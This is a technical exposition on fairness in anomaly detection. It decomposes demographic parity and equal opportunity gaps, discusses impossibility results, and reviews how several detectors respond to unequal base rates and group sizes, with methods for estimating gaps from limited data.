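A detector flags a group's true anomalies at the true positive rate and its normal cases at the false positive rate. The group's flag rate is the average of the two, weighted by the base rate:

flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

In the running example, group A's flag rate is 2% × 75% + 98% × 5% = 1.5% + 4.9% = 6.4%. Group B's is 6% × 75% + 94% × 5% = 4.5% + 4.7% = 9.2%.

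The equal opportunity gap compares only the true positive rates. The demographic parity gap compares the whole right-hand side, including the base rate, which no choice of threshold can change. Rearranging the formula shows how much the base rate matters:

flag rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 5%, each extra percentage point of base rate adds 0.7 points to the flag rate.

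### Splitting the demographic parity gap

The same formula divides the demographic parity gap exactly into a part for each rate that can differ between the groups:

demographic parity gap = mean base rate × TPR gap + (1 − mean base rate) × FPR gap + base-rate gap × mean of (TPR − FPR)

Each gap is group B's rate minus group A's, so it can be negative. Each mean is the unweighted average of the two groups' values, so the mean base rate is 4%, although only 2.8% of the whole population are fraudsters. The derivation uses the fact that the change in a product of two factors equals the mean of the first factor times the change in the second, plus the mean of the second times the change in the first.

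1. Applied to base rate × TPR, this gives mean base rate × TPR gap + mean TPR × base-rate gap.
2. Applied to (1 − base rate) × FPR, it gives (1 − mean base rate) × FPR gap − mean FPR × base-rate gap. The minus sign appears because a higher base rate means fewer normal cases.
3. Adding the two results and collecting the base-rate gap gives the split.

In the running example, the TPR and FPR gaps are both zero, so the demographic parity gap is 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The table applies the split to this detector, a perfect one, and the variations from earlier sections, with all entries in percentage points.

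| Detector | From the TPR gap | From the FPR gap | From the base-rate gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Perfect detector | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Group B's TPR is 50% | −1.0 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Group B's FPR is 15% | 0 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 12.2 |
| Both base rates are 2%, group B's FPR is 7.9% | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

The top and bottom rows have the same demographic parity gap, and both have an equal opportunity gap of zero. But when split, the demographic parity gap comes entirely from fraud in the top row and entirely from false alarms in the bottom row.

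For a perfect detector, TPR − FPR is 100%, so the demographic parity gap equals the base-rate gap. More generally, if a detector has the same error rates in both groups, making it more accurate widens the demographic parity gap. Raising the TPR from 75% to 95% in both groups would increase the gap from 2.8 to 3.6 points. An operator who tracked only the flag rates would think the detector had got worse.

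Cutting false alarms changes the ratio of flag rates more than their difference, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates. If the FPR fell from 5% to 1% in both groups, the difference would rise only slightly, from 2.8 to 3.0 percentage points. But the flag rates would fall to 2.5% for group A and 5.4% for group B, so group B's rate would be 2.2 times group A's instead of 1.44 times.

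### What rare anomalies do to the weights

The weights in the split explain why the demographic parity gap is a poor guide to the equal opportunity gap in anomaly detection. At a mean base rate of 4%, the TPR gap has a weight of 0.04 and the FPR gap a weight of 0.96. A 20-point TPR gap therefore contributes 0.8 points to the demographic parity gap, less than the 0.96 points from a 1-point FPR gap.

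When anomalies are rare, differences in flag rates mostly reflect differences in false positives, along with whatever the base-rate gap adds. Suppose the detector stopped catching fraudsters in group B but still flagged 5% of its honest members. Group B's flag rate would fall from 9.2% to 4.7%. It would fall by the same amount if the detector caught as many fraudsters as before but its FPR dropped from 5% to about 0.2%. The flag rate alone therefore can't show whether the detector has become much worse or much better.

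The parts can also cancel each other out. In the third row of the table, the detector misses half of group B's fraudsters, and the demographic parity gap is smaller than in the running example. If it caught only 34 of the 120, it would flag 128 of group B's 2,000 people (34 correctly and 94 falsely), or 6.4%, the same rate as in group A. The demographic parity gap would then be zero, while the equal opportunity gap would be −47 points. The split needs signed gaps because with absolute values the parts would not add up and the cancellation would be hidden.

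The split depends on a convention. When group B differs from group A in both base rate and TPR, part of the gap comes from the two differences combined, and using the means divides that part equally between them. An analyst who measured every change from group A's rates would instead report 2.8 points from base rates in the third row, −0.5 from the TPR gap and −1.0 from the combination, which still total 1.3. The split also does not predict what would happen if base rates changed, because for some detectors the TPR itself shifts with the base rate.

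Arnold, Dobbie and Hull made a similar division in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, for an algorithm that recommends which defendants in New York City to release before trial. It recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than black defendants with identical potential for misconduct before trial. That difference made up 77% of a total racial gap of about 10 points, so differences in misconduct could explain less than a quarter of the gap. The algorithm learned from labelled cases and was not an anomaly detector, but the result shows that base rates need not explain all of a real gap, even though they do in the running example.

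Because of the base-rate part, a detector can pass a parity test and later fail it without any change to the detector. The detector in the running example would flag 7.8% of each group in test data where both groups had a 4% base rate, but it has a parity gap of 2.8 percentage points when deployed on the example's population. Bargh and colleagues call this a form of deployment bias, so the base-rate comparison they advise has to cover the data the model is applied to as well as its training and test data.

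### When equal flag rates and equalised odds can coexist

Under equalised odds, the parts of the split that come from the TPR gap and the FPR gap are zero, and what remains is:

demographic parity gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

Bargh and colleagues prove that a detector can have both equal flag rates and equalised odds only if the groups' base rates are equal or its TPR equals its FPR. They subtract one group's flag-rate formula from the other's. Under equalised odds, the result is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR. The flag rates are equal only if this product is zero, which requires one of the two differences to be zero.

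A detector with equal TPR and FPR is useless, because it flags fraudsters and honest people at the same rate, and its precision in each group is no better than the base rate. Its overall flag rate is also the same as its TPR and FPR, so an operator who wanted to flag 30% of people this way would have to flag 30% of the honest ones. Bargh and colleagues conclude that random selection is the only solution where base rates differ and both conditions are necessary. The selection need not be literally random, since flagging everyone born in March would probably have much the same effect.

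A better-known theorem, by Chouldechova, concerns precision instead of flag rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) states that if base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot combine equalised odds with predictions that mean the same thing in both groups. In the running example, equalised odds holds, but a flag is correct 23.4% of the time in group A and 48.9% of the time in group B. A perfect detector is an exception to Chouldechova's theorem, because all its flags are correct in both groups. Under equalised odds, however, it has the largest possible demographic parity gap, and only a useless detector, the exception to the flag-rate theorem, has no gap.

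The theorem concerns exact equality, and the conflict can be small in practice. If the base rates were 0.1% and 0.3%, a detector with equalised odds and a TPR above its FPR would have a demographic parity gap of at most 0.2 percentage points. The ratio of the groups' flag rates could still be as high as 3, but for a given TPR it would fall as the FPR rose. With a TPR of 75%, the ratio would be 1.86 at an FPR of 0.1% and 1.03 at an FPR of 5%.

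### Lines of equal flag rate

Bargh and colleagues also present the theorem as a picture. They plot FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, so that each point is a possible pair of rates for a group. For a given base rate, the points that produce the same flag rate lie on a straight line:

TPR = (1 − 1 ÷ base rate) × FPR + flag rate ÷ base rate

The line slopes downwards because, with a fixed number of flags, each flag on an honest person leaves one fewer for a fraudster. The slope is −49 for group A and about −16 for group B, the negative of the number of honest people per fraudster in each group. In group A, one extra point of FPR uses as many flags as 49 points of TPR, so its line is almost vertical.

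If both groups have the same flag rate, their lines cross where FPR and TPR both equal that rate. This point lies on the diagonal TPR = FPR, where detectors do no better than chance. The lines are straight and have different slopes, so they cross only there. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so both must be at this point, which proves the theorem again.

In the picture, the line for the group with the lower base rate is always to the right above the crossing point, where useful detectors lie, so if the groups have equal flag rates and equal TPRs, that group must have the higher FPR. In the running example, if the 696 flags are divided in proportion to population, a TPR of 75% in both groups would mean an FPR of 5.6% in group A and 2.6% in group B.

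### Equal flag rates with equal true positive rates

A detector can have equal flag rates and equal true positive rates across groups with unequal base rates if its false positive rates differ. The impossibility results are for separation, another name for equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. Some accounts overstate the conflict by extending these results to equal opportunity. Shekhar and colleagues, for example, infer from them that a detector cannot exactly satisfy both parity and equal opportunity.

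Defrance and De Bie (2023) prove this while showing that any two of seven common fairness measures can hold together when base rates differ. Under their equations, equal flag rates and equal TPRs require the group with fewer anomalies to make up for its smaller share of correct flags with more false ones. In the running example, correct flags amount to 1.5% of group A's members and 4.5% of group B's. False flags amount to 4.7% of group B's members, so group A needs false flags for 7.7% of its members, 3 points more, to match group B's flag rate.

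They also list equal flag rates, equal TPRs and equal FPRs as a possible trio. This does not contradict the theorem, because their solution forces the TPR to equal the FPR. The trio counts as possible because their definition requires only that each cell of the groups' tables can take a range of values. They meant the definition to exclude combinations that leave a classifier useless, but it does not exclude this one.

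In an example from Bargh and colleagues, a bank preselects mortgage applicants whom it expects to repay. The base rate of repayment is 33% among 6,000 experienced workers and 10% among 2,000 young ones. At the paper's operation point C, the TPR is 0.7 in both groups, but the FPR is 0.10 for experienced workers and 0.256 for young ones. The bank preselects 30% of each group, or 1,800 experienced workers, of whom 1,400 would repay, and 600 young ones, of whom 140 would. At operation point D, the bank preselects 35% of each group. The FPR is 0.3 in both groups, but the TPR is 0.45 for experienced workers and 0.8 for young ones.

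Bargh and colleagues describe point C as favouring the young workers, because more of those who would not repay are approved. In fraud flagging, the same pattern would burden honest people in the group with less fraud.

The operator in the running example could, on paper, close the 2.8-point gap in several ways:

| Change | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | Flag rate in both groups | Equal opportunity gap |
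|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 more false flags in group A | 75%, 75% | 7.9%, 5% | 9.2% | 0 |
| 56 fewer false flags in group B | 75%, 75% | 5%, 2.0% | 6.4% | 0 |
| 56 fewer fraudsters caught in group B | 75%, 28% | 5%, 5% | 6.4% | −47 points |

Adding false flags in group A would raise their number from 392 to 616 and reduce the group's precision from 23.4% to 16.3%, without giving anyone more protection from fraud. Catching more fraudsters in group A could not close the gap, because the group has only 160 and flagging all of them would raise its flag rate only from 6.4% to 6.9%.

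### Why thresholds cannot produce this result

When the threshold falls, the detector flags more people, so the TPR and FPR both rise or stay the same. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If two groups share an ROC curve, a TPR of 75% corresponds to the same FPR in both, here 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each group does not close both gaps, because any pair of thresholds that equalises the TPRs also equalises the FPRs, and by the theorem the flag rates must then differ.

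The exception is a curve with a flat stretch, where lowering the threshold flags more honest people but no more fraudsters. Otherwise the operator would have to worsen detection in group A on purpose, for example by raising its threshold and then flagging some of the remaining people at random until the TPR returned to 75%. Few operators could defend wrongly flagging 224 more people to make two percentages equal.

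Reducing false flags in group B is more attractive, but it requires better information about that group, such as records that separate unusual but honest payments from fraud. Group B would then have a better ROC curve than group A. If the same information helped equally in group A, the groups would share a curve again and the gap in flag rates would return. Group B may also start with the worse curve, as it would if its members scored highly only because they were rare. Better information could then reduce both the unfair excess of false flags and the demographic parity gap.

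Bargh and colleagues use a shared ROC curve in their mortgage example to show the effect of different thresholds. If the bank preselects 30% of each group, the groups fall at different points on the curve. The young workers have both the higher TPR and the higher FPR, so equal flag rates create an equal opportunity gap. If the bank instead uses one point for everyone, chosen so that it preselects 30% of the experienced workers, the FPR is about 8% in both groups. The flag-rate formula implies that the bank would then preselect only about 15% of the young workers.

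An auditor without labels therefore cannot tell from flag rates whether error rates are equal across groups, since either can be equal when the other is not. Bargh and colleagues point out that an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing flag rates for profiling algorithms but does not explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates.

### A lower bound on errors under parity

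If base rates differ, equal flag rates also guarantee some errors. Zhao and Gordon put a minimum on them. They define a group's error rate as the share of its members whom the classifier gets wrong, counting missed anomalies and false flags alike, and prove that under demographic parity:

group A's error rate + group B's error rate ≥ base-rate gap

Here the base-rate gap is an absolute value. The proof has two steps:

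1. A group's flag rate exceeds its base rate by its false flags minus its missed anomalies, divided by its size. False flags and misses can offset each other in this difference, but they add up in the error rate. The flag rate and the base rate therefore cannot be further apart than the error rate.
2. Under parity, both groups have the same flag rate. Each group's base rate lies within that group's error rate of this common value, so the distance between the two base rates is at most the sum of the error rates.

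At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. If parity holds only approximately, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the base-rate gap minus the demographic parity gap.

In the running example, exact parity would require the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 4 points. The actual detector has a demographic parity gap of 2.8 points, which lowers that minimum to 1.2. Its error rates are 5.4% and 6.2%, which sum to 11.6 points, so the bound hardly constrains it. A detector that flagged nobody would satisfy parity with error rates of 2% and 6%. Their sum, 8 points, is lower than the actual detector's, although this detector would catch no fraud.

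The bound is weak for anomaly detection because the gap between two base rates cannot exceed the higher one. When anomalies are rare in both groups, the minimum sum of the groups' error rates is small, however badly parity damages detection. If the base rates were 0.1% and 0.3%, the minimum would be 0.2 percentage points. The bound is more informative when outcomes are common and base rates differ widely. In Zhao and Gordon's extreme case, every member of one group is positive and no member of the other is. Any classifier that gives everyone the same answer is wrong about one entire group, so the error rates sum to 100%, exactly the minimum.

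The bound also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If the detector with a perfect ranking flagged the top 2% of each group, it would make no errors in group A. In group B it would flag 40 fraudsters and miss 80, an error rate of 4%, so the sum would equal the minimum. Flagging the top 6% of each group would also give a sum of 4 points, but the errors would be 320 false flags in group A. An operator who wanted the lowest overall error would choose the 2% rate, with 80 errors instead of 320. But all 80 errors would fall in the smaller group, and the equal opportunity gap would be −67 points. Zhao and Gordon warn in general terms that overall error can be small even if a minority group's error is large.

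They tested the theory on Adult, a census data set in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. During training, a second neural network predicted each person's sex from the income model's internal features, and the income model was penalised when those predictions were correct. Without this penalty, the demographic parity gap was 18.9 points and the two groups' error rates added up to 27.5. A moderate penalty reduced the gap to 3.2 points and raised the sum to 29.5. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap only to 2.8 points but raised the sum to 36.0. The theoretical minimum for the sum at that gap was about 17, so most of the error came from the difficulty of predicting income and from the training method, rather than from error that parity makes unavoidable.

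### Precision under equal flag rates

Shekhar and colleagues considered another goal for a fair detector, that the share of true anomalies among a group's flagged members should equal the group's base rate. Investigators' findings would then give later models an undistorted picture of each group. But they prove that if flag rates are equal and overall precision is better than random selection would achieve, precision must exceed the base rate in at least one group:

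1. Overall precision is an average of the groups' precisions, weighted by each group's share of the flags.
2. The overall base rate is an average of the groups' base rates, weighted by each group's share of the population.
3. Under parity, these two sets of weights are the same. If neither group's precision exceeded its base rate, overall precision could not exceed the overall base rate.

Without parity the claim can fail. An operator who flagged 500 random members of group B and nobody in group A could expect a precision of 6%, more than twice the overall base rate of 2.8%, despite doing no better than chance within group B. When flag rates are equal, any advantage over random selection has to come from telling people apart within at least one group, but not necessarily both. The earlier detector that was accurate in group A and random in group B meets the claim's conditions.

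Since exact preservation is impossible, Shekhar and colleagues consider a weaker version, in which the ratio between the groups' precisions matches the ratio between their base rates. They prove that precision then exceeds the base rate in both groups. A short proof starts from the definition of precision:

precision = base rate × TPR ÷ flag rate

If the ratios match, precision is the same multiple of the base rate in each group. Under parity, overall precision is also that multiple of the overall base rate, so it exceeds the precision of random selection only if the multiple is greater than 1.

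The formula also implies that, when flag rates are equal, the weaker goal is equivalent to equal opportunity for any detector that catches some anomalies in each group. The multiple is TPR ÷ flag rate, so it is the same in both groups exactly when the TPRs are. For example, the detector with 224 extra false flags in group A has a precision of 16.3% in group A and 48.9% in group B, each about 8 times the group's base rate. A model trained on those findings would learn the correct threefold difference between the groups but greatly overestimate how common fraud was in both.

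## How detectors themselves react to unequal base rates

The formulas for flag rates hold each group's TPR and FPR fixed and vary only the base rate. That works for a detector that learned from normal cases alone and keeps a fixed threshold, because its scores don't depend on how many anomalies appear later. But many unsupervised detectors score the same unlabelled data they learn from, including the anomalies. If more members of a group commit fraud, fraud becomes less unusual in that group, and the detector's TPR and FPR there can change along with the base rate.

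### How four detectors score a case

Ding and colleagues studied how unequal base rates affect four detectors. Two of them, Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest, apply a fixed definition of an outlier. The other two are neural networks that learn what normal data look like.

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. The operator chooses a number of neighbours, *k*, and the detector works in four steps:

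1. For every case, it finds the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, called the *k*-distance.
2. It calculates a "reachability distance" from the case to each of its *k* nearest neighbours. This is the actual distance or the neighbour's own *k*-distance, whichever is larger.
3. It averages the reachability distances. The case's local density is 1 divided by that average.
4. It divides the neighbours' average local density by the case's own. The result is the anomaly score.

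A score near 1 means the case's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions. A score of 3 means the neighbours' regions are three times as dense on average, so the case is probably an outlier.

Ding and colleagues used the default settings for Isolation Forest, which isolates cases with random cuts. With these settings, it averages over 100 trees, or series of cuts, each made on a random sample of 256 cases. A random cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, so cases in sparse regions get higher scores.

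An autoencoder's anomaly score is the squared distance between a case and the version the network rebuilds after compressing it. Training reduces the sum of these scores over all cases, which favours common patterns. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, split this sum by group and point out that the larger group's part dominates. The network therefore learns that group's patterns better and rebuilds members of the smaller group less accurately.

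The fourth detector, FairOD, is an autoencoder whose training also pushes towards equal flag rates and the base detector's ranking within each group.

### How clustered anomalies hide one another

A detector that looks for isolated cases can miss anomalies that resemble each other, a problem called masking. Fraudsters who all use the same trick, for example, may be far from honest customers in the data but close to one another. If LOF compares each of them only with the others, none looks unusual.

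Ding and colleagues work out when this happens in an idealised case. Suppose that *m* anomalies form one cluster, that the typical distance between neighbours is *c* both inside the cluster and among normal cases, and that the cluster lies a larger distance Δ from the normal cases. If *k* is no larger than *m*, an anomaly's nearest neighbours are all anomalies, and its score is about 1, the same as a normal case's. If *k* is larger than *m*, some of the neighbours are normal cases, and their formula simplifies to:

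anomaly's LOF score = *m*/*k* + (1 − *m*/*k*) × Δ/*c*

The score is a weighted average of 1 and Δ/*c*. It gets closer to 1 as the share of fellow anomalies among the neighbours grows.

Masking depends on the number of anomalies in a cluster, not directly on the base rate. In the running example, group B has the higher base rate, but group A has more fraudsters, 160 against 120. Suppose each group's fraudsters form one cluster and Δ is 5 times *c*. With *k* = 200, group A's fraudsters would score 1.8 and group B's 2.6. With *k* = 150, group A's would score 1 and be indistinguishable from the honest members, while group B's would still score 1.8. The choice of *k* alone could therefore create a large equal opportunity gap, with the lower TPR in the group where fraud is rarer.

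Isolation Forest is less prone to masking because a single cut can separate a whole cluster of anomalies from the normal cases. Its sampling probably helps too. If a group has 100 anomalies in a data set of 2,000, a sample of 256 contains only about 13 of them, so the cluster is much sparser in the sample used to build each tree.

### Removing anomalies from one group

To test the effect of base rates, Ding and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same base rate, either 5% or 10%. Each person had 15 features. Five differed between the groups but were unrelated to risk, five distinguished anomalies from normal cases, and five were irrelevant. The anomalies formed a cluster in one version of the data and were scattered in the other.

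The researchers then deleted anomalies at random from one group, with probabilities from 1% to 80%. In the data with 10% base rates, this left that group with between 99 and 20 anomalies, while the other kept its 100. At 80% deletion, the reduced group had a base rate of 2.2% (20 of 920). For each data set, they set the threshold so that the total number of flags equalled the total number of true anomalies. They averaged the results over 10 simulations for LOF and Isolation Forest and 5 for the neural networks.

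All four detectors flagged the thinned group at a rate above that group's base rate, and with lower precision than in the intact group. Ding and colleagues conclude that all four are vulnerable to unequal base rates.

However, this result could occur without any change in the detectors' error rates. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of anomalies in both groups when the intact group has 100 and the thinned group 20. It makes 120 flags, of which 96 are correct and 24 are false. Each group has 900 normal cases, so equal FPRs would put 12 false flags in each:

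| | Intact group | Thinned group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 2.2% |
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| False flags | 12 | 12 |
| Flag rate | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| Precision | 87% | 57% |

The detector satisfies equalised odds, yet it flags the thinned group at a rate above that group's base rate and the intact group at a rate below its own. LOF's results with scattered anomalies fit this pattern, because TPRs and FPRs hardly differed between the groups but precision was lower in the thinned one. The finding shared by all four detectors is therefore weak evidence that base rates change how detectors behave, since much of it could result from the same arithmetic that separates the two gaps when error rates are fixed.

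Clustered anomalies provide stronger evidence. When the anomalies were clustered, LOF's TPR fell in the intact group, which now had the higher base rate, and rose in the thinned group. Its FPR rose in both groups. Because the number of flags equaled the number of anomalies, there was one false flag for each missed anomaly.

Ding and colleagues attribute the lower TPR to masking. The intact group had 100 anomalies throughout, but the researchers chose the best-performing *k* for each data set, and *k* fell from 239 to 160 as they removed anomalies from the other group. If Δ is again 5 times *c*, the formula gives anomalies in both groups a score of about 3.3 at the start. At the end, they score 2.5 in the intact group and 4.5 in the thinned group. When a detector's settings depend on the whole data set, removing anomalies from one group can make the other group's anomalies harder to find.

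Masking lowers the TPR in the group with more anomalies, which can shrink the demographic parity gap while opening an equal opportunity gap. This happened in the earlier example, where the detector missed half of group B's fraudsters.

Isolation Forest avoided masking and had a higher TPR in the thinned group, though lower precision. The autoencoder still found the thinned group's anomalies, because deleting a few cases barely changed its training data. FairOD also had lower precision in the thinned group, and lower precision there would be unavoidable under exact demographic parity. With 120 flags for 1,920 people, parity would put about 58 flags in the thinned group. That group has only 20 anomalies, so precision there could not exceed 35%. The other 62 flags would leave at least 38 of the intact group's 100 anomalies undetected.

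Deleting anomalies imitates a data set in which one group's frauds went unrecorded. To test whether real differences have the same effect, Ding and colleagues also simulated groups whose base rates differed from the start, keeping the total number of anomalies constant, and found similar results. This makes sense for detectors that use no labels, since their input is the same whether a group's missing anomalies went unrecorded or never existed.

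Overall performance, measured mainly by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), stayed fairly stable in the base-rate experiment. AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. An operator who monitored only AUROC could miss the changes within the groups.

### Removing people instead of anomalies

A gap in flag rates can also appear when base rates are equal. In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues deleted members of one group at random, normal cases and anomalies alike, so its base rate stayed about the same but the group shrank by up to 80%. The detectors reacted in different ways:

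| Detector | After removing anomalies from one group | After removing members of one group at random |
|---|---|---|
| LOF | Thinned group flagged above its base rate, with lower precision; lower TPR in the intact group if anomalies are clustered | Lower flag rate in the thinned group; higher FPR and lower precision in the intact group |
| Isolation Forest | Thinned group flagged above its base rate, with lower precision | Much higher flag rate and FPR in the thinned group, with lower precision |
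| Autoencoder | Thinned group flagged above its base rate, with lower precision | Higher flag rate and FPR in the thinned group, with lower precision, but less extreme than for Isolation Forest |
| FairOD | Thinned group flagged above its base rate, with lower precision | Little difference between the groups |

LOF and Isolation Forest moved in opposite directions because they use density differently. Deleting people from a group leaves the rest further apart. LOF compares each anomaly with its neighbours, so an anomaly stands out less when its normal neighbours are also further apart. In the formula, *c* grows and Δ/*c* falls towards 1. The thinned group also had fewer anomalies to mask one another, which should have raised their scores, but the wider spacing apparently mattered more. Isolation Forest makes its cuts across the whole data set, so it quickly isolates people in the sparser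 group, including normal ones.

Replacing LOF with Isolation Forest could therefore reverse the sign of the demographic parity gap even if the same people were committing fraud, so an operator can't tell from the gap alone which group has the higher base rate. In the running example, group B is a quarter the size of group A, and that alone could raise or lower its flag rate, depending on the detector.

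Differences within a group also affect detectors' errors. When Ding and colleagues altered some members' features so that one group broke into many small clusters, LOF wrongly flagged the clusters as anomalies. Beyond a certain point, it flagged no one in the other group and so missed all of that group's true anomalies. Isolation Forest was more robust because it could still separate true anomalies by splitting on the features related to risk. In another experiment, making one group's features more variable raised that group's false positives when anomalies were scattered but had little effect when they were clustered.

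### Evidence from images

Studies of real data also find that group size affects detectors. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained detectors on healthy chest X-rays from three large collections. They varied each group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant. In every group, half of the test images showed disease, so differences in base rates could not explain the results.

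The detectors performed better on a group when it supplied more of the training images. The relationship was nearly linear, with correlations of 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. The performance measure combined the TPR for all patients with the FPR for one group, so a low value meant the detector raised more false alarms in that group for the same overall TPR. When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the detector still performed better on men in all three collections. Meissen and colleagues conclude that some groups are harder for these detectors to learn.

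This can make precision differ widely between groups. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, where the two groups came from different collections, a detector called MCM flagged 327 images in the larger group, 73% of them correctly, and 873 in the smaller group, 27% of them correctly.

The choice of detector can also matter as much as the data. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, applied two neural detectors, an autoencoder and Deep SVDD, to 63,233 photographs of faces from two collections. Deep SVDD learns to map normal cases close to a central point and scores each case by its distance from that point. In one collection, the autoencoder flagged people with beards at more than three times the rate of everyone else, while the ratio for Deep SVDD was only 1.27. In the other collection, both ratios were below 1.1.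 Under 2% of the groups they examined had unequal flag rates with both detectors in both collections. These comparisons use only flag rates, so they don't distinguish false alarms from correct detections.

### How far the simulation applies

Ding and colleagues used simulated data because nobody knows which biases a real data set contains. They drew features from simple bell-shaped distributions and changed one property at a time, whereas in practice a group may be small, varied and higher in fraud all at once. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that the groups are far apart and that distances within each are uniform. If fraudsters from both groups used the same method and formed one mixed cluster, masking could hide members of both.

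The researchers also had information that operators usually lack: they used the labels to choose *k* and the autoencoder's settings, and they knew how many people to flag. This helped them rule out poor settings as the cause of unfairness, but their results probably understate the problems of an untuned detector. At the highest deletion rate, for example, *k* = 50 would meet the idealised condition for masking all 100 clustered anomalies in the intact group but not the 20 in the thinned group. And if an operator still flagged 200 people after the number of anomalies fell from 200 to 120, at least 80 flags would be false.

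Both of the older detectors in the study remain in use. *RIFT* (2026) proposes a new isolation-based method and compares it with nine established detectors, including LOF and Isolation Forest. On the smaller data sets, Isolation Forest had a mean AUROC of 0.756, slightly higher than the new method's two main versions. The comparison covers overall detection, not differences between groups.

Recent work on fairness has not settled the question of base rates either. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes a small test on the COMPAS data that treats the risk of reoffending as the anomaly and compares a detector's AUROC for people on either side of age 25. The paper uses AUROC partly because it does not depend on the share of anomalies. This makes the comparison of rankings fairer but leaves out the direct effect of base rates on flag rates and precision.

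Training only on normal cases would avoid masking by anomalies in the training data. *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* takes this approach and maps normal data from different groups to a common distribution. But this requires knowing which cases are normal. If investigators have overlooked more fraud in one group, more of that group's fraud cases will be labelled normal, and the detector may learn to treat fraudulent behaviour as ordinary.

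## Estimating the gaps from limited and selective data

An auditor rarely knows every person's group, flag and true status, as we do in the running example. More often, the auditor has a limited number of records, labels for only some of them, and sometimes no record of group membership. These shortages usually affect estimates of the equal opportunity gap more than estimates of the demographic parity gap, because only true anomalies count towards the equal opportunity gap.

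### Standard errors

The plug-in estimator replaces each probability in a gap's definition with the share observed in the data. Its standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next:

standard error = √(rate in A × (1 − rate in A) ÷ number in A + rate in B × (1 − rate in B) ÷ number in B)

The standard error of the demographic parity gap uses each group's flag rate and total number of members, while that of the equal opportunity gap uses each group's TPR and number of true anomalies. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true gap in about 95% of samples.

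| | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in A and B | 6.4%, 9.2% | 75%, 75% |
| Numbers in A and B | 8,000 and 2,000 people | 160 and 120 fraudsters |
| Estimated gap | 2.8 points | 0 |
| Standard error | 0.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.2 points | −10 to +10 points |

The second margin is more than seven times as wide as the first because it is based on 280 fraudsters rather than 10,000 people. To cut it to 1.4 points, the auditor would need about 15,500 known fraudsters, and therefore data on about 555,000 people at the same base rates. Even unlimited data on group A, the larger group, would reduce the margin for the flag-rate gap only from 1.4 to 1.3 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from group B.

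These intervals treat the 10,000 people as a sample from a larger group, such as everyone the detector will score in future. An operator who only wants to know what happened to these 10,000 can count the flags, and the gap of 2.8 points then has no sampling error.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove that the approximation behind such intervals holds for large samples, and use it to replace fixed tolerances with a significance test. Under a tolerance of 10 points, a gap of 12 points is a violation whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. Under their test, a gap is a violation if it is too large to attribute to chance. They compared the two rules on 20 training and test splits each of the Adult and COMPAS data. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the tolerance in roughly half the splits, while the test gave the same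 result in all of them. For one large group in Adult, the gap stayed within the tolerance but was statistically significant.

A statistically significant gap is not necessarily unfair. The 2.8-point gap in the running example is four standard errors from zero, so it would count as a parity violation under the test, even though the error rates are equal and the gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. With a million people in each group, even a 0.1-point gap would be significant.

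The test is also easy to pass with little data, because wide intervals will usually include zero. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes metrics, also built from hypothesis tests, that encourage operators to gather more data. Requiring the operator to show that the gap is smaller than a stated tolerance is one way to create that incentive. With an interval from −10 to +10 points, the operator in the running example could not show that the TPR gap is below 5 points, even though the true gap is zero.

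### Intervals for small groups

The bootstrap measures the same uncertainty by simulation. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form the interval. Ferrara and colleagues note that for moderate and large groups, this gives the same answer as the formula but takes more computation.

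Both the standard error formula and the bootstrap can fail in very small groups. If a group has five known fraudsters and the detector caught all of them, the estimated TPR is 100%, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap sample also gives 100%. But a detector with a true TPR of 75% would catch all five about a quarter of the time. Ferrara and colleagues found this problem in the Adult dataset, where one group had only two people in the test data. Both methods put that group's gap in positive predictions between −20.4 and −19.2 points, a range far too narrow for a sample of two.

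They recommend a Bayesian interval when any of the four counts behind a gap is below 30. For a TPR gap it works like this:

1. Before seeing the data, treat every possible TPR as equally likely.
2. For each group, draw a TPR at random from the beta distribution with parameters (caught + 1) and (missed + 1), which favours values that fit the data.
3. Subtract one group's draw from the other's.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

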